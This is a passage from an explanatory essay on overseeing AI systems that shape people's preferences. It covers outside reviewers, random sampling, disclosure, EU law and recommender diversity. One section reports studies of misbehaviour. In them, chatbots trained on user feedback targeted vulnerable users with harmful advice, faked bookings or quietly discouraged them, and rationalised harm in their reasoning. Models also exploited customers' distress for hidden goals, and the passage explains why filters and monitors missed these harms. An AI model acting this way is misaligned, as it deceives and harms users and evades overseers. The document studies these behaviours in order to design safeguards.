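An occupant needs someone outside the system to interpret her early records and someone independent to hear her appeals. A friend or relative, a professional, a panel or another AI model could do this work. The table shows one way to divide it.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may block | How the reviewer stays outside the system's influence |
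|---|---|---|---|
| A friend or relative she names | The occupant herself, in private, and a short yearly summary of how her life has changed | May pause a change while somebody else looks into it | Lives outside her world and hears from her directly |
| A professional, such as a therapist | Interviews and whatever records she agrees to share | Changes within the professional's expertise, such as a plan to treat her grief | The operator neither chooses nor pays the professional |
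| A panel | Appeals, new designs and a sample of logs from many worlds | Whole designs and kinds of influence | Members serve fixed terms and employ their own researchers |
| Another AI model | Every planned action and the forecast of its effects | Single actions, before they happen | A different developer trains it on different data |

Only the AI model could check every action, so much depends on how well automated review works.

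### A test of automated review

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users and then tried to stop the resulting manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the chatbot learned to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the bottom-rated sixteenth.

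The chatbot worked in four settings. As a therapist, it talked to people tempted by things like drugs, gambling or theft. As a booking assistant, it used a ticketing tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. It also advised people who were unsure whether to try something risky, and answered political questions. Within a few rounds, the therapist encouraged the temptations and the booking assistant reported bookings it had never made. The adviser left out the risks, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views.

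At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In an example from a run with 10% vulnerable users, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small amount would get him through the week. The chatbot tells him to take some if its notes describe him as overly dependent on its guidance, but urges him not to if they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family.

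The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users from less obvious clues. In one variation, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to identify vulnerable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

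The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tested four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
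- a written set of principles to apply
- a harm score from 1 to 5, removing anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with the rejected conversations used as examples to avoid

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This happened even though the filter had access to the failed bookings and had instructions to treat hiding them as deception.

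A reviewer whose verdicts shape training also selects for whatever that reviewer misses. Suppose users rate a lie about the booking 0.9, a subtle discouragement 0.7 and an honest admission of failure 0.3. If the filter removes only the lies, discouragement becomes the highest-rated behaviour left to imitate. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

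Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The result is less certain because the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience. Training on real users' reactions has produced milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained heavily to earn "love" reactions began to overuse affectionate goodbyes, with the share of its replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot project that decided against training directly on predicted user reactions, partly because users tended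 to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

### What newer tests have found

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied how much information a chatbot had about its users. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. When the model had information about what each user wanted, it mostly singled out those who wanted validation and endorsed them whether or not they were at fault. Without that information, it became more likely to endorse everyone.

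The researchers measured this with posts by Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong and whom other users had judged to be at fault. For every extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the share of these people the model judged not at fault rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Asking the model to be honest gave no measurable protection. The share rose by 11 points among people who asked and 13 among those who didn't. Standard tests missed this general shift. A reviewer who compares how a system treats vulnerable and other users could detect targeting but might also miss the shift, because the system is equally lenient with everyone.

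Stronger reviewers do not necessarily catch what weaker ones miss. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a reply is harmful. On a set with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies. Another safety model confidently passed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three expected if the two models' errors were independent. In a later audit, 10 confidently passed replies were harmful according to human labels, but two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at most one. These 10 replies are a small sample of borderline cases, since the two annotators never both called the same one harmful. They also involve help with harmful requests rather than manipulation.

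The study's training results were more encouraging. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, but rose in both runs that rounded this probability to a yes or no. With the yes-or-no reward, the answers within most groups for a question received identical scores, so those groups provided no training signal.

Outside auditors have a harder job because they may see only the conversation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund every time until the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it. Of 15 models, 14 followed such hidden goals, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. One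 recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly followed them.

The researchers then tested whether a detector could distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Guessing would be right half the time. Detectors trained for the task were right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without that training were right at most 62% of the time. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. This matters in a personal world, where the system could find weaknesses peculiar to one person. That system might also have learned its goals from feedback, whereas the goals behind the test replies came from an instruction.

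### What a random check misses

Human reviewers can read only a sample. If a share p of conversations is harmful and a reviewer reads n at random, the chance of missing every harmful one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no harmful ones. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer has to read 149. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful conversation. A reviewer who recognises three quarters of them would find none in a sample of 50 about 47% of the time.

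Serious harm may be much rarer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to assess 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. The most common severe problem, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At exactly one in a thousand, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 95% chance of finding none, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours. Reviewing only complaints would not help much, because among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

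An AI model could select which conversations people review. Suppose 2% of conversations are harmful, and a screening model flags 5% of all conversations, including 80% of the harmful ones. Then 32% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and a reviewer who reads ten of them has only about a 2% chance of finding no harmful ones. Reviewers would still need to read some unflagged conversations to find harm that the screening model can't recognise.

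The sample also has to include the users who are harmed. In the therapy experiment, the harm affected 2% of users, so a reviewer who checked 50 random users could easily miss it. A friend of a vulnerable user might need to see only one conversation to notice it.

### Friends, supporters and guardians

ChatGPT has offered a limited form of review by friends since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult names another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in. It includes no chat details, and the contact cannot block anything.

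OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that adoption of the feature was good but gave no numbers. For *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), an NPR reporter checked with her editor and several other users, and none had received a notice about it. When a colleague asked the chatbot about the feature, it first replied that she might be thinking of another app. Psychologists interviewed for the story saw some promise in the feature. People in one support organisation's focus groups had wanted to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But one psychologist warned that people seriously considering suicide often see themselves as a burden and may be reluctant to sign up as a result.

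The scheme gets several things right for an occupant, who could choose a friend as her reviewer early and know when an alert might go out. But it responds to a crisis, so a woman slowly losing interest in her sister would never trigger it. The friend also hears nothing until the company's monitoring triggers an alert. The friend would need to make regular visits that the system could not cancel.

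Disability law has long dealt with the question of how much power to give a friend. Under supported decision-making, a disabled person chooses people to help her understand her options and communicate her choice, but she makes the decision. Under guardianship, a court gives somebody else the power to decide for her. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians over two decades. In 20 cases it examined closely, guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The office could not determine how common such abuse was. Supporters can also pressure people, and because research on supported decision-making consists largely of small pilot projects, its record is hard to compare with guardianship's. Still, a friend who can pause the system has much less opportunity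 for abuse than one who can overrule the occupant or control her money.

Reviewers can be useless if they have no power. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite some expert testers' doubts. It later committed to blocking releases over problems of this kind, even when users' ratings look good.

### Choosing who ranks the feed

Users could also let somebody outside the platform make some of the decisions. In 2020 a Stanford group led by political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter and rank a platform's content for users who chose them. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feeds other people have built. Maria could keep her news app and let a library, a newspaper or a friend's software decide the order of the articles.

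A language model can also do the ranking on the user's behalf. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) presents a method for building a personal recommender on top of an existing platform without collecting additional data. *InstructAgent* (Xu, 2025) puts an AI agent between the user and the platform's recommender as a shield. The agent follows the user's written instructions and learns from her feedback. On four datasets, it improved on the best rival methods by an average of 16.6% on measures of ranking quality and reduced echo-chamber effects. These tests do not show whether such an agent would slow drift in a real person's preferences over months or years.

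Outside ranking removes the platform's control over the order of the feed, but the new provider may have similar incentives. If Maria's agent learns from her clicks over a long horizon, it could gain from hooking her on scandals, just as the platform did. A provider would have less reason to steer her if it were paid a flat fee and its software did not learn from her later responses. She should also be able to switch providers without losing her history, since losing it would make a bad provider harder to leave. Even a good provider can only rearrange what the platform supplies. In the browser-extension experiments described earlier, reranking people's feeds changed their political attitudes only slightly.

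### Reviewing a personal world

Because a personal world has no fixed stock of posts to rank, an outside provider could instead veto planned events or run some of the characters itself. The second option would keep a single policy from directing everyone the occupant meets.

The system makes too many decisions for people to review each one. If it makes one significant decision every minute of a sixteen-hour day, it makes 960 a day and about 14 million in forty years. A friend who visits the user four times a year would see her about once for every 88,000 decisions. An AI reviewer could check them all, but if it wrongly blocked 1%, it would interrupt her about ten times a day.

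Checking choices one at a time could also miss the occupant's gradual drift away from her sister, because no single evening looks wrong. The friend who visits four times a year might notice that the occupant no longer mentions her sister. People therefore seem better suited to judging long-term patterns and whole designs, with AI models checking single actions for lies or threats.

That friend has to be a real person, because the system controls the artificial ones. Ideally, he would also live outside any adapted world. If he has spent twenty years in one, his own standards may have drifted, and if the same company built both worlds, they may have drifted in the same direction as hers. The two friends could then agree that nothing was wrong for the same reason that two safety models pass the same harmful reply. The system also controls what he sees when he visits her world, so they should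 sometimes meet elsewhere. If most people eventually lived in personal worlds, suitable reviewers would be hard to find.

Reviewers may also impose their own values. The sister could review changes because she knows the occupant well, but she would lose by the change under review. She might object to fewer visits even if the occupant had good reasons for wanting them, or consider the cello a waste of time. Requiring reviewers to apply the occupant's own records and explain their decisions would limit this, and so would letting the occupant replace them. But the system could then escape review by encouraging the occupant to choose a lenient reviewer. A waiting period and a second reviewer named before the occupant moved in would make that harder.

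Good review also conflicts with privacy. The logs of a personal world would record nearly everything the occupant did and said, including what she told companions she believed were her closest friends. Knowing that her sister might read them could change how she lives. An AI reviewer could read the logs and pass on only short warnings, but her human reviewers would then depend on its judgement about what to report. The occupant could decide in advance who may open the full record and on what grounds, and a panel member who has never met her could do the reading.

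Finally, operators must not use the reviewers' verdicts in the reward or to choose between versions of the system. Otherwise they could end up favouring systems whose influence reviewers cannot see.

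## Telling people how they are being influenced

Reviewers see only part of an occupant's life, and she is the one who has to live with the changes, so a designer could also tell her how the system is influencing her. Disclosure is easy to add to an existing product, and European law already requires some of it. But disclosure doesn't change the system's incentives, so it protects her only if she notices the information, understands it and can act on it.

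### Four kinds of disclosure

| What the person learns | Example from Maria's feed | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system is adapting | "This feed changes according to what you click." | Switch the adaptation off, or avoid clicking on things she doesn't want more of |
| Why she is seeing an item | "You read two articles about this actor." | Correct a misreading |
| What goal the system pursues | "We train this feed to get as many clicks as possible." | Treat its suggestions with suspicion, or choose a feed with another goal |
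| How she has changed | "Your interest in scandals has doubled since March." | Decide whether she welcomes the change, and try to reverse it if she doesn't |

Explaining why the system showed someone a particular item helps most when the system has misjudged their interests. For example, a student who clicked on political content because his friends were in the photos could reply that he does not care about politics. Telling people the system's goal helps when changing their preferences would serve that goal. Neither explanation would reveal drift caused by exposure alone, but a report on how the person's preferences have changed could.

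An explanation can also be true and still mislead. After a year, Maria's feed could accurately label a story about a scandal as recommended because she likes such stories. She would learn more if the label included that she clicked on 20% of them when she joined and clicks on 80% now.

### What a drift report would contain

Suppose an occupant has lived in her world for four years. A useful report on her relationship with her sister might include:

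- Her own dated answers. She rated their closeness 8 out of 10 when she moved in and 5 this year.
- A comparison. Among similar people on the waiting list, the average fell by half a point. That suggests an induced shift of about 2.5 points, though the report should say that this is an estimate based on averages.
- What the system did. It arranged 900 evenings with artificial friends and 30 with her sister.
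- What the system gained. It earned more reward on the evenings with artificial friends.
- What she had asked for. Her first record told the system to protect this relationship.
- What she can do now. She can go back to the old schedule for a few months, stop the system from arranging company on certain evenings, or send the report to her reviewer.

Asking people about their preferences can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, they like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their answers depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. The report should therefore use the same questions in the same order each year. It should also collect this year's answers before showing the user her old ones, since she may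 otherwise move her new answers closer to them to seem consistent.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what their recommenders show. A platform that offers several versions of its recommender must let users switch between them easily from where the recommendations appear. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things like someone's interests. A chronological feed of the accounts a person follows would meet the Article 38 requirement.

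These rules mostly cover the first two kinds of disclosure, and a platform can comply by giving a general explanation. Neither article requires a platform to tell users how their preferences have changed.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially influence behaviour and cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have to assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

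The ban on manipulative techniques would be hard to apply to slow drift. It covers influence that leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so regulators would have the same trouble finding a baseline as researchers do. The woman who lost interest in her sister might have no case, since nobody deceived her and she doesn't feel harmed.

### The Dutch case against Meta

In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose these feeds, but the option was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). In October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and make the option easy to reach. The court found that making people choose repeatedly led to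 "choice fatigue".

Meta introduced the changes for Dutch users in January 2026, although about 4% of users waited until at least mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Meta no longer disputed in that appeal that it had broken the law, but said it would dispute this in separate proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where a win could let it restore the old design.

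Bits of Freedom had also complained that the unprofiled feed lacked some of the apps' essential functions. The appeal court did not consider this because the group had not attached a legal claim to it. The complaint matters for design because people may keep a feed they distrust if leaving it means losing features they need.

Similar disputes are likely elsewhere. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint about YouTube, arguing that the rule on easy access also covers the option without profiling. Article 44 of the Act requires the European Commission to support voluntary standards for these choice screens (Council of the EU). According to Fabbri, the Commission had given no official guidance on how platforms should design them as of July 2026.

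### Whether people use the controls

Nobody seems to have published good figures on how many people choose an unprofiled feed. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to help it find out. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed, but people who join a paid study about their feed may not be typical.

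There is more evidence on whether YouTube's buttons work. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers to use a browser extension for rejecting videos. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube a signal, except in a control group. Compared with that group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%.

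Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a much better result for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their simulated users watched many videos on one topic and then pressed the button repeatedly, which removed 88% of the homepage recommendations on that topic. The button had little effect on those beside each video. The two studies counted unwanted videos differently, and few real people would press a button so persistently. In the same paper's survey of 300 American users, 44% did not know the button existed.

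### Whether labels and warnings protect people

Telling people that a message comes from an AI does not seem to protect them from being persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policy. Most believed the labels, which named either an AI or a human expert as the author, but the labels did not affect how much the messages changed their views.

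Telling people that an AI wrote what they are reading can even make them easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions like whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and others knew they were talking to a chatbot, though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who knew argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

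Warnings about the AI's purpose work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot meant to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade people, and that the models may present evidence selectively. Without the warning, views moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this shift by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points) and did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

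In one of the two experiments, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Perhaps people could already see which way the chatbot was pushing them and needed a reason to doubt its evidence. The experiments did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate and useful arguments.

Timing may also matter. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reviews research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when warned at the moment of manipulation.

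Labels on products have worked less well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue to promote. The table shows how often people chose a promoted book.

| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that placed promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
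| Chatbot that placed promoted books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that argued for promoted books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that argued for promoted books and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The labels and warning together lowered the figure by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the uncertainty, the true reduction could be about 12 points. Picking at random would have given about 20%, so even a 12-point reduction would be less than a third of the chatbot's effect.

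Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected the label on a book with bias in the chatbot's advice. A label explaining how the chatbot promoted the book might therefore work better than the word "Sponsored", but the study did not test one.

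Notices that tell people a system is adapting have been tested much less. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people each had four conversations with a persuasive chatbot and learned before the third that it would now read their heart rate and pupil size. Because everyone learned this at the same point, the design cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of practice.

### Open and covert persuasion

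*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

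Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The comparison does not show that openness makes persuasion stronger. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a user to bring it up. Some of the open conversation's effect would also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of one persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the same share lasted here, 8 or 9 points would remain, still far more than 1.

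To isolate the effect of openness, researchers have to give two groups the same kind of conversation and warn only one of them. When Orchinik and Rand did this, the warning halved the conversation's persuasive effect. A warning can therefore weaken persuasion and still leave it powerful.

Secrecy also limits how persuasive a system can be. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot was less persuasive when it was told to hide its intent. Requiring hidden promotion to be labelled could therefore raise the share of people who choose a promoted book, from 40.7% to 55.5% on those figures, even though more of them would know it was being promoted.

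Covert influence is not always weak. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Here the task guaranteed that the subject would come up.

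Outside experiments, people who know that a conversation is meant to persuade them can decline it. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and UK saw openly persuasive political outreach as less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom. People in the UK were also less willing to take part. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because people outside them can decline. This freedom may help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion working at scale in the real world.

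### Disclosure in a personal world

An occupant of a personal world cannot easily decline a conversation when the system controls everyone who might start one. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment could only try to persuade people when its topic came up, but the system running a personal world could have a friend raise the topic at breakfast every day, and this would seem natural. The small effect of covert persuasion in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that it would be harmless in a personal world.

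Much of the influence would also involve no argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A system that arranges company the occupant enjoys more than her sister's does neither, so a warning about one-sided evidence would not help her notice the influence during a pleasant evening with friends.

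Even a warning that weakened the system's influence every day would not stop slow drift. In the earlier example, tiny shifts closed 77% of the gap between a person's view and the system's over forty years. If a warning halved each of those shifts, they would still close 52% of the gap.

A drift report is better suited to slow change, but the system that causes the drift also holds the records. It could accurately report that the occupant has made four close friends but mention her sister only on the last page. If she can discuss the report with the system, it could also persuade her not to worry. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. An outside party should therefore choose the questions and write the report, using records that the system cannot edit.

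By the time the woman reads the report, she has already changed. If her closeness to her sister has fallen from 8 to 5, she may now feel that she used to depend too much on her family. To make the report useful despite this, she could decide before moving in how large a shift should trigger sending a copy to her reviewer, whatever she thinks of the shift by then.

People would soon ignore frequent notices. At the earlier rate of one decision a minute, a system that told her about only 1% of its decisions would send her about 140,000 notices in forty years. The Dutch court thought people would tire of having to choose a feed again each time they opened an app. A yearly report is easier to take seriously, but preferences could drift for a whole year before it arrives. The system could instead send a report whenever a protected preference moves by more than an agreed amount, provided someone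 measures that preference often enough.

Yampolskiy's proposal that occupants forget they are in a simulation would make honest disclosure nearly impossible. An occupant could not learn that the system chose her friends' opinions without also learning that her friends are simulated. She could agree beforehand that only her reviewer will see reports of this influence, but then she could not act on them herself.

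## Keeping variety in what people encounter

Unlike a label or a drift report, a rule that keeps Maria's feed varied requires no action from her, because cooking clips and court reports keep appearing among the celebrity scandals whether or not she requests them. Such a rule can also counter drift caused by exposure alone. Most recommenders already run a diversifying step before they show a list, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* Platforms do this for their own reasons, such as keeping users from leaving and attracting newer creators, so the resulting variety may do little to prevent drift.

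### Making a list less repetitive

The commonest method, re-ranking, takes the items a recommender has already found and reorders them so that near-duplicates fall down the list. A standard version, maximal marginal relevance, fills the list one place at a time. For each remaining item it calculates

score = w × relevance − (1 − w) × similarity

Relevance is the system's estimate of how much the person will like the item, similarity is how closely the item resembles those already on the list, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.

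Suppose Maria's list already contains a story about an actor's scandal. Item A, another story about the same actor, has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8. Item B, a report on the corruption trial, has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2. B scores higher at w = 0.7, 0.43 to 0.39, but A scores higher at w = 0.9, 0.73 to 0.61. The two tie at w = 0.75.

This rule compares items with each other, not with the range of Maria's interests, so it mainly makes the list look varied. Ten scandals about ten different actors might pass. A tempting enough item can also overcome the penalty. If A's relevance rose to 1.0, it would be chosen even at w = 0.7, by 0.46 to 0.43.

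In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) randomly assigned readers of the Dutch news site NU.nl to one of four versions of its recommendations for two weeks. Two versions started with twice as many articles as they needed and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest, measuring similarity by shared words in one version and by a language model's representation of the text in the other. A third rotated through the site's six topics, taking the best remaining article from each.

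| Version | Click rate | Average similarity between articles | Most common number of topics in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Topic rotation | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Removal by shared words | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Removal by language model | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |

Topic rotation put five topics in most lists, but the articles were almost as alike as before. The same celebrity, for example, can appear under sports, culture and general news. The language-model version reduced similarity the most, as expected, since it optimised the same measure. It also got the most clicks. In a follow-up survey, however, readers rated its lists as more relevant than the undiversified ones but slightly less varied, though the difference in variety could be due to chance. Only about 180 people answered each week, and the two versions ran in different weeks.

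### Protecting a person's range of interests

Calibration keeps a list in proportion to what the person has chosen before. In an example from Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, someone who has clicked on 20 politics articles and 80 sports articles should get a newsletter with about 20% politics and 80% sports. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

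D = Σ p log(p/q)

In this formula, p is a topic's share of past clicks, q is its share of the new list, and the sum runs over all topics. With two politics articles in a newsletter of ten, D is 0. With one it is 0.04, and with five it is 0.19. Subtracting a multiple of D from the recommender's score favors keeping some politics even when more sport would get more clicks.

Calibration therefore stops a large interest from crowding out a small one. It also discourages growth in the small one, since in this example five politics articles count as a worse match than one. Because p comes from clicks, calibration reproduces whatever drift has already happened. Once scandals make up 60% of Maria's clicks, the target for her feed is also 60% scandals. The designer could use only the clicks from her first months, but that risks locking her into her early interests.

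A minimum share reserves places on the list. For example, a rule might require at least two articles in ten to come from outside Maria's three favourite topics. Those places cannot go to a scandal story, however enticing it is. The protection depends on how the designer defines the categories, as the rotation at NU.nl showed. A minimum for cooking, which Maria has said she wants to keep up, protects part of her range, while a minimum number of topics may only change how the list looks.

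Deliberate exploration shows people things outside their record to find out whether they like them. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, describes a version for films:

1. Group the films by their descriptions.
2. Find the three groups from which the user has recently watched the most.
3. Fill two thirds of the list with random films from the other groups.
4. Fill the rest from the three favourites.

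Exploration can uncover interests that the system has underestimated. The celebrity bedtime videos in China seem to have done this by accident, and Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could design campaigns to do it on purpose. But the system may then exploit a new interest as narrowly as the old ones, so exploration protects a person's range only if it continues.

### Feedback loops in simulations

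Early simulations suggested that recommenders narrow what people choose. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and trained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. The users' behaviour became more alike without making them better off, and those who benefited least converged the most. Because the model kept users' underlying preferences fixed, it shows a change only in what they chose.

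In a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues that let users' interests change, adding randomness to a recommender's choices usually slowed the growth of extreme interests. But randomness could also speed up that growth by helping the recommender discover which items' appeal grew fastest. The most reliable remedy was a steady supply of new items, with a limit on how often the system showed each one. This is practical for individual videos, but if the runaway interest is in a whole category, such as celebrity scandals, the platform would need a steady supply of new categories.

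In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used more realistic simulations to re-examine the finding, from some earlier studies, that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied. They started from the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. They also varied the share of choices that came from recommendations, from none to all.

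The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations consumed more evenly than those who relied on them less. On Amazon this difference was small and depended on the recommender. But within each simulation, individual consumption grew less even from month to month. They conclude that comparing people only at the end hid this steady narrowing.

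The narrowing also appeared when users ignored recommendations completely, so the study does not show that recommenders caused it. The model of unaided choice may have contributed, since it drew 40% of a user's options from items the user already consumed often and another 40% from items popular with everyone, leaving 20% for anything new.

The effect of recommendations on whole populations was clearer but varied between the two datasets. On Amazon, one recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between shoppers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most about 15%.

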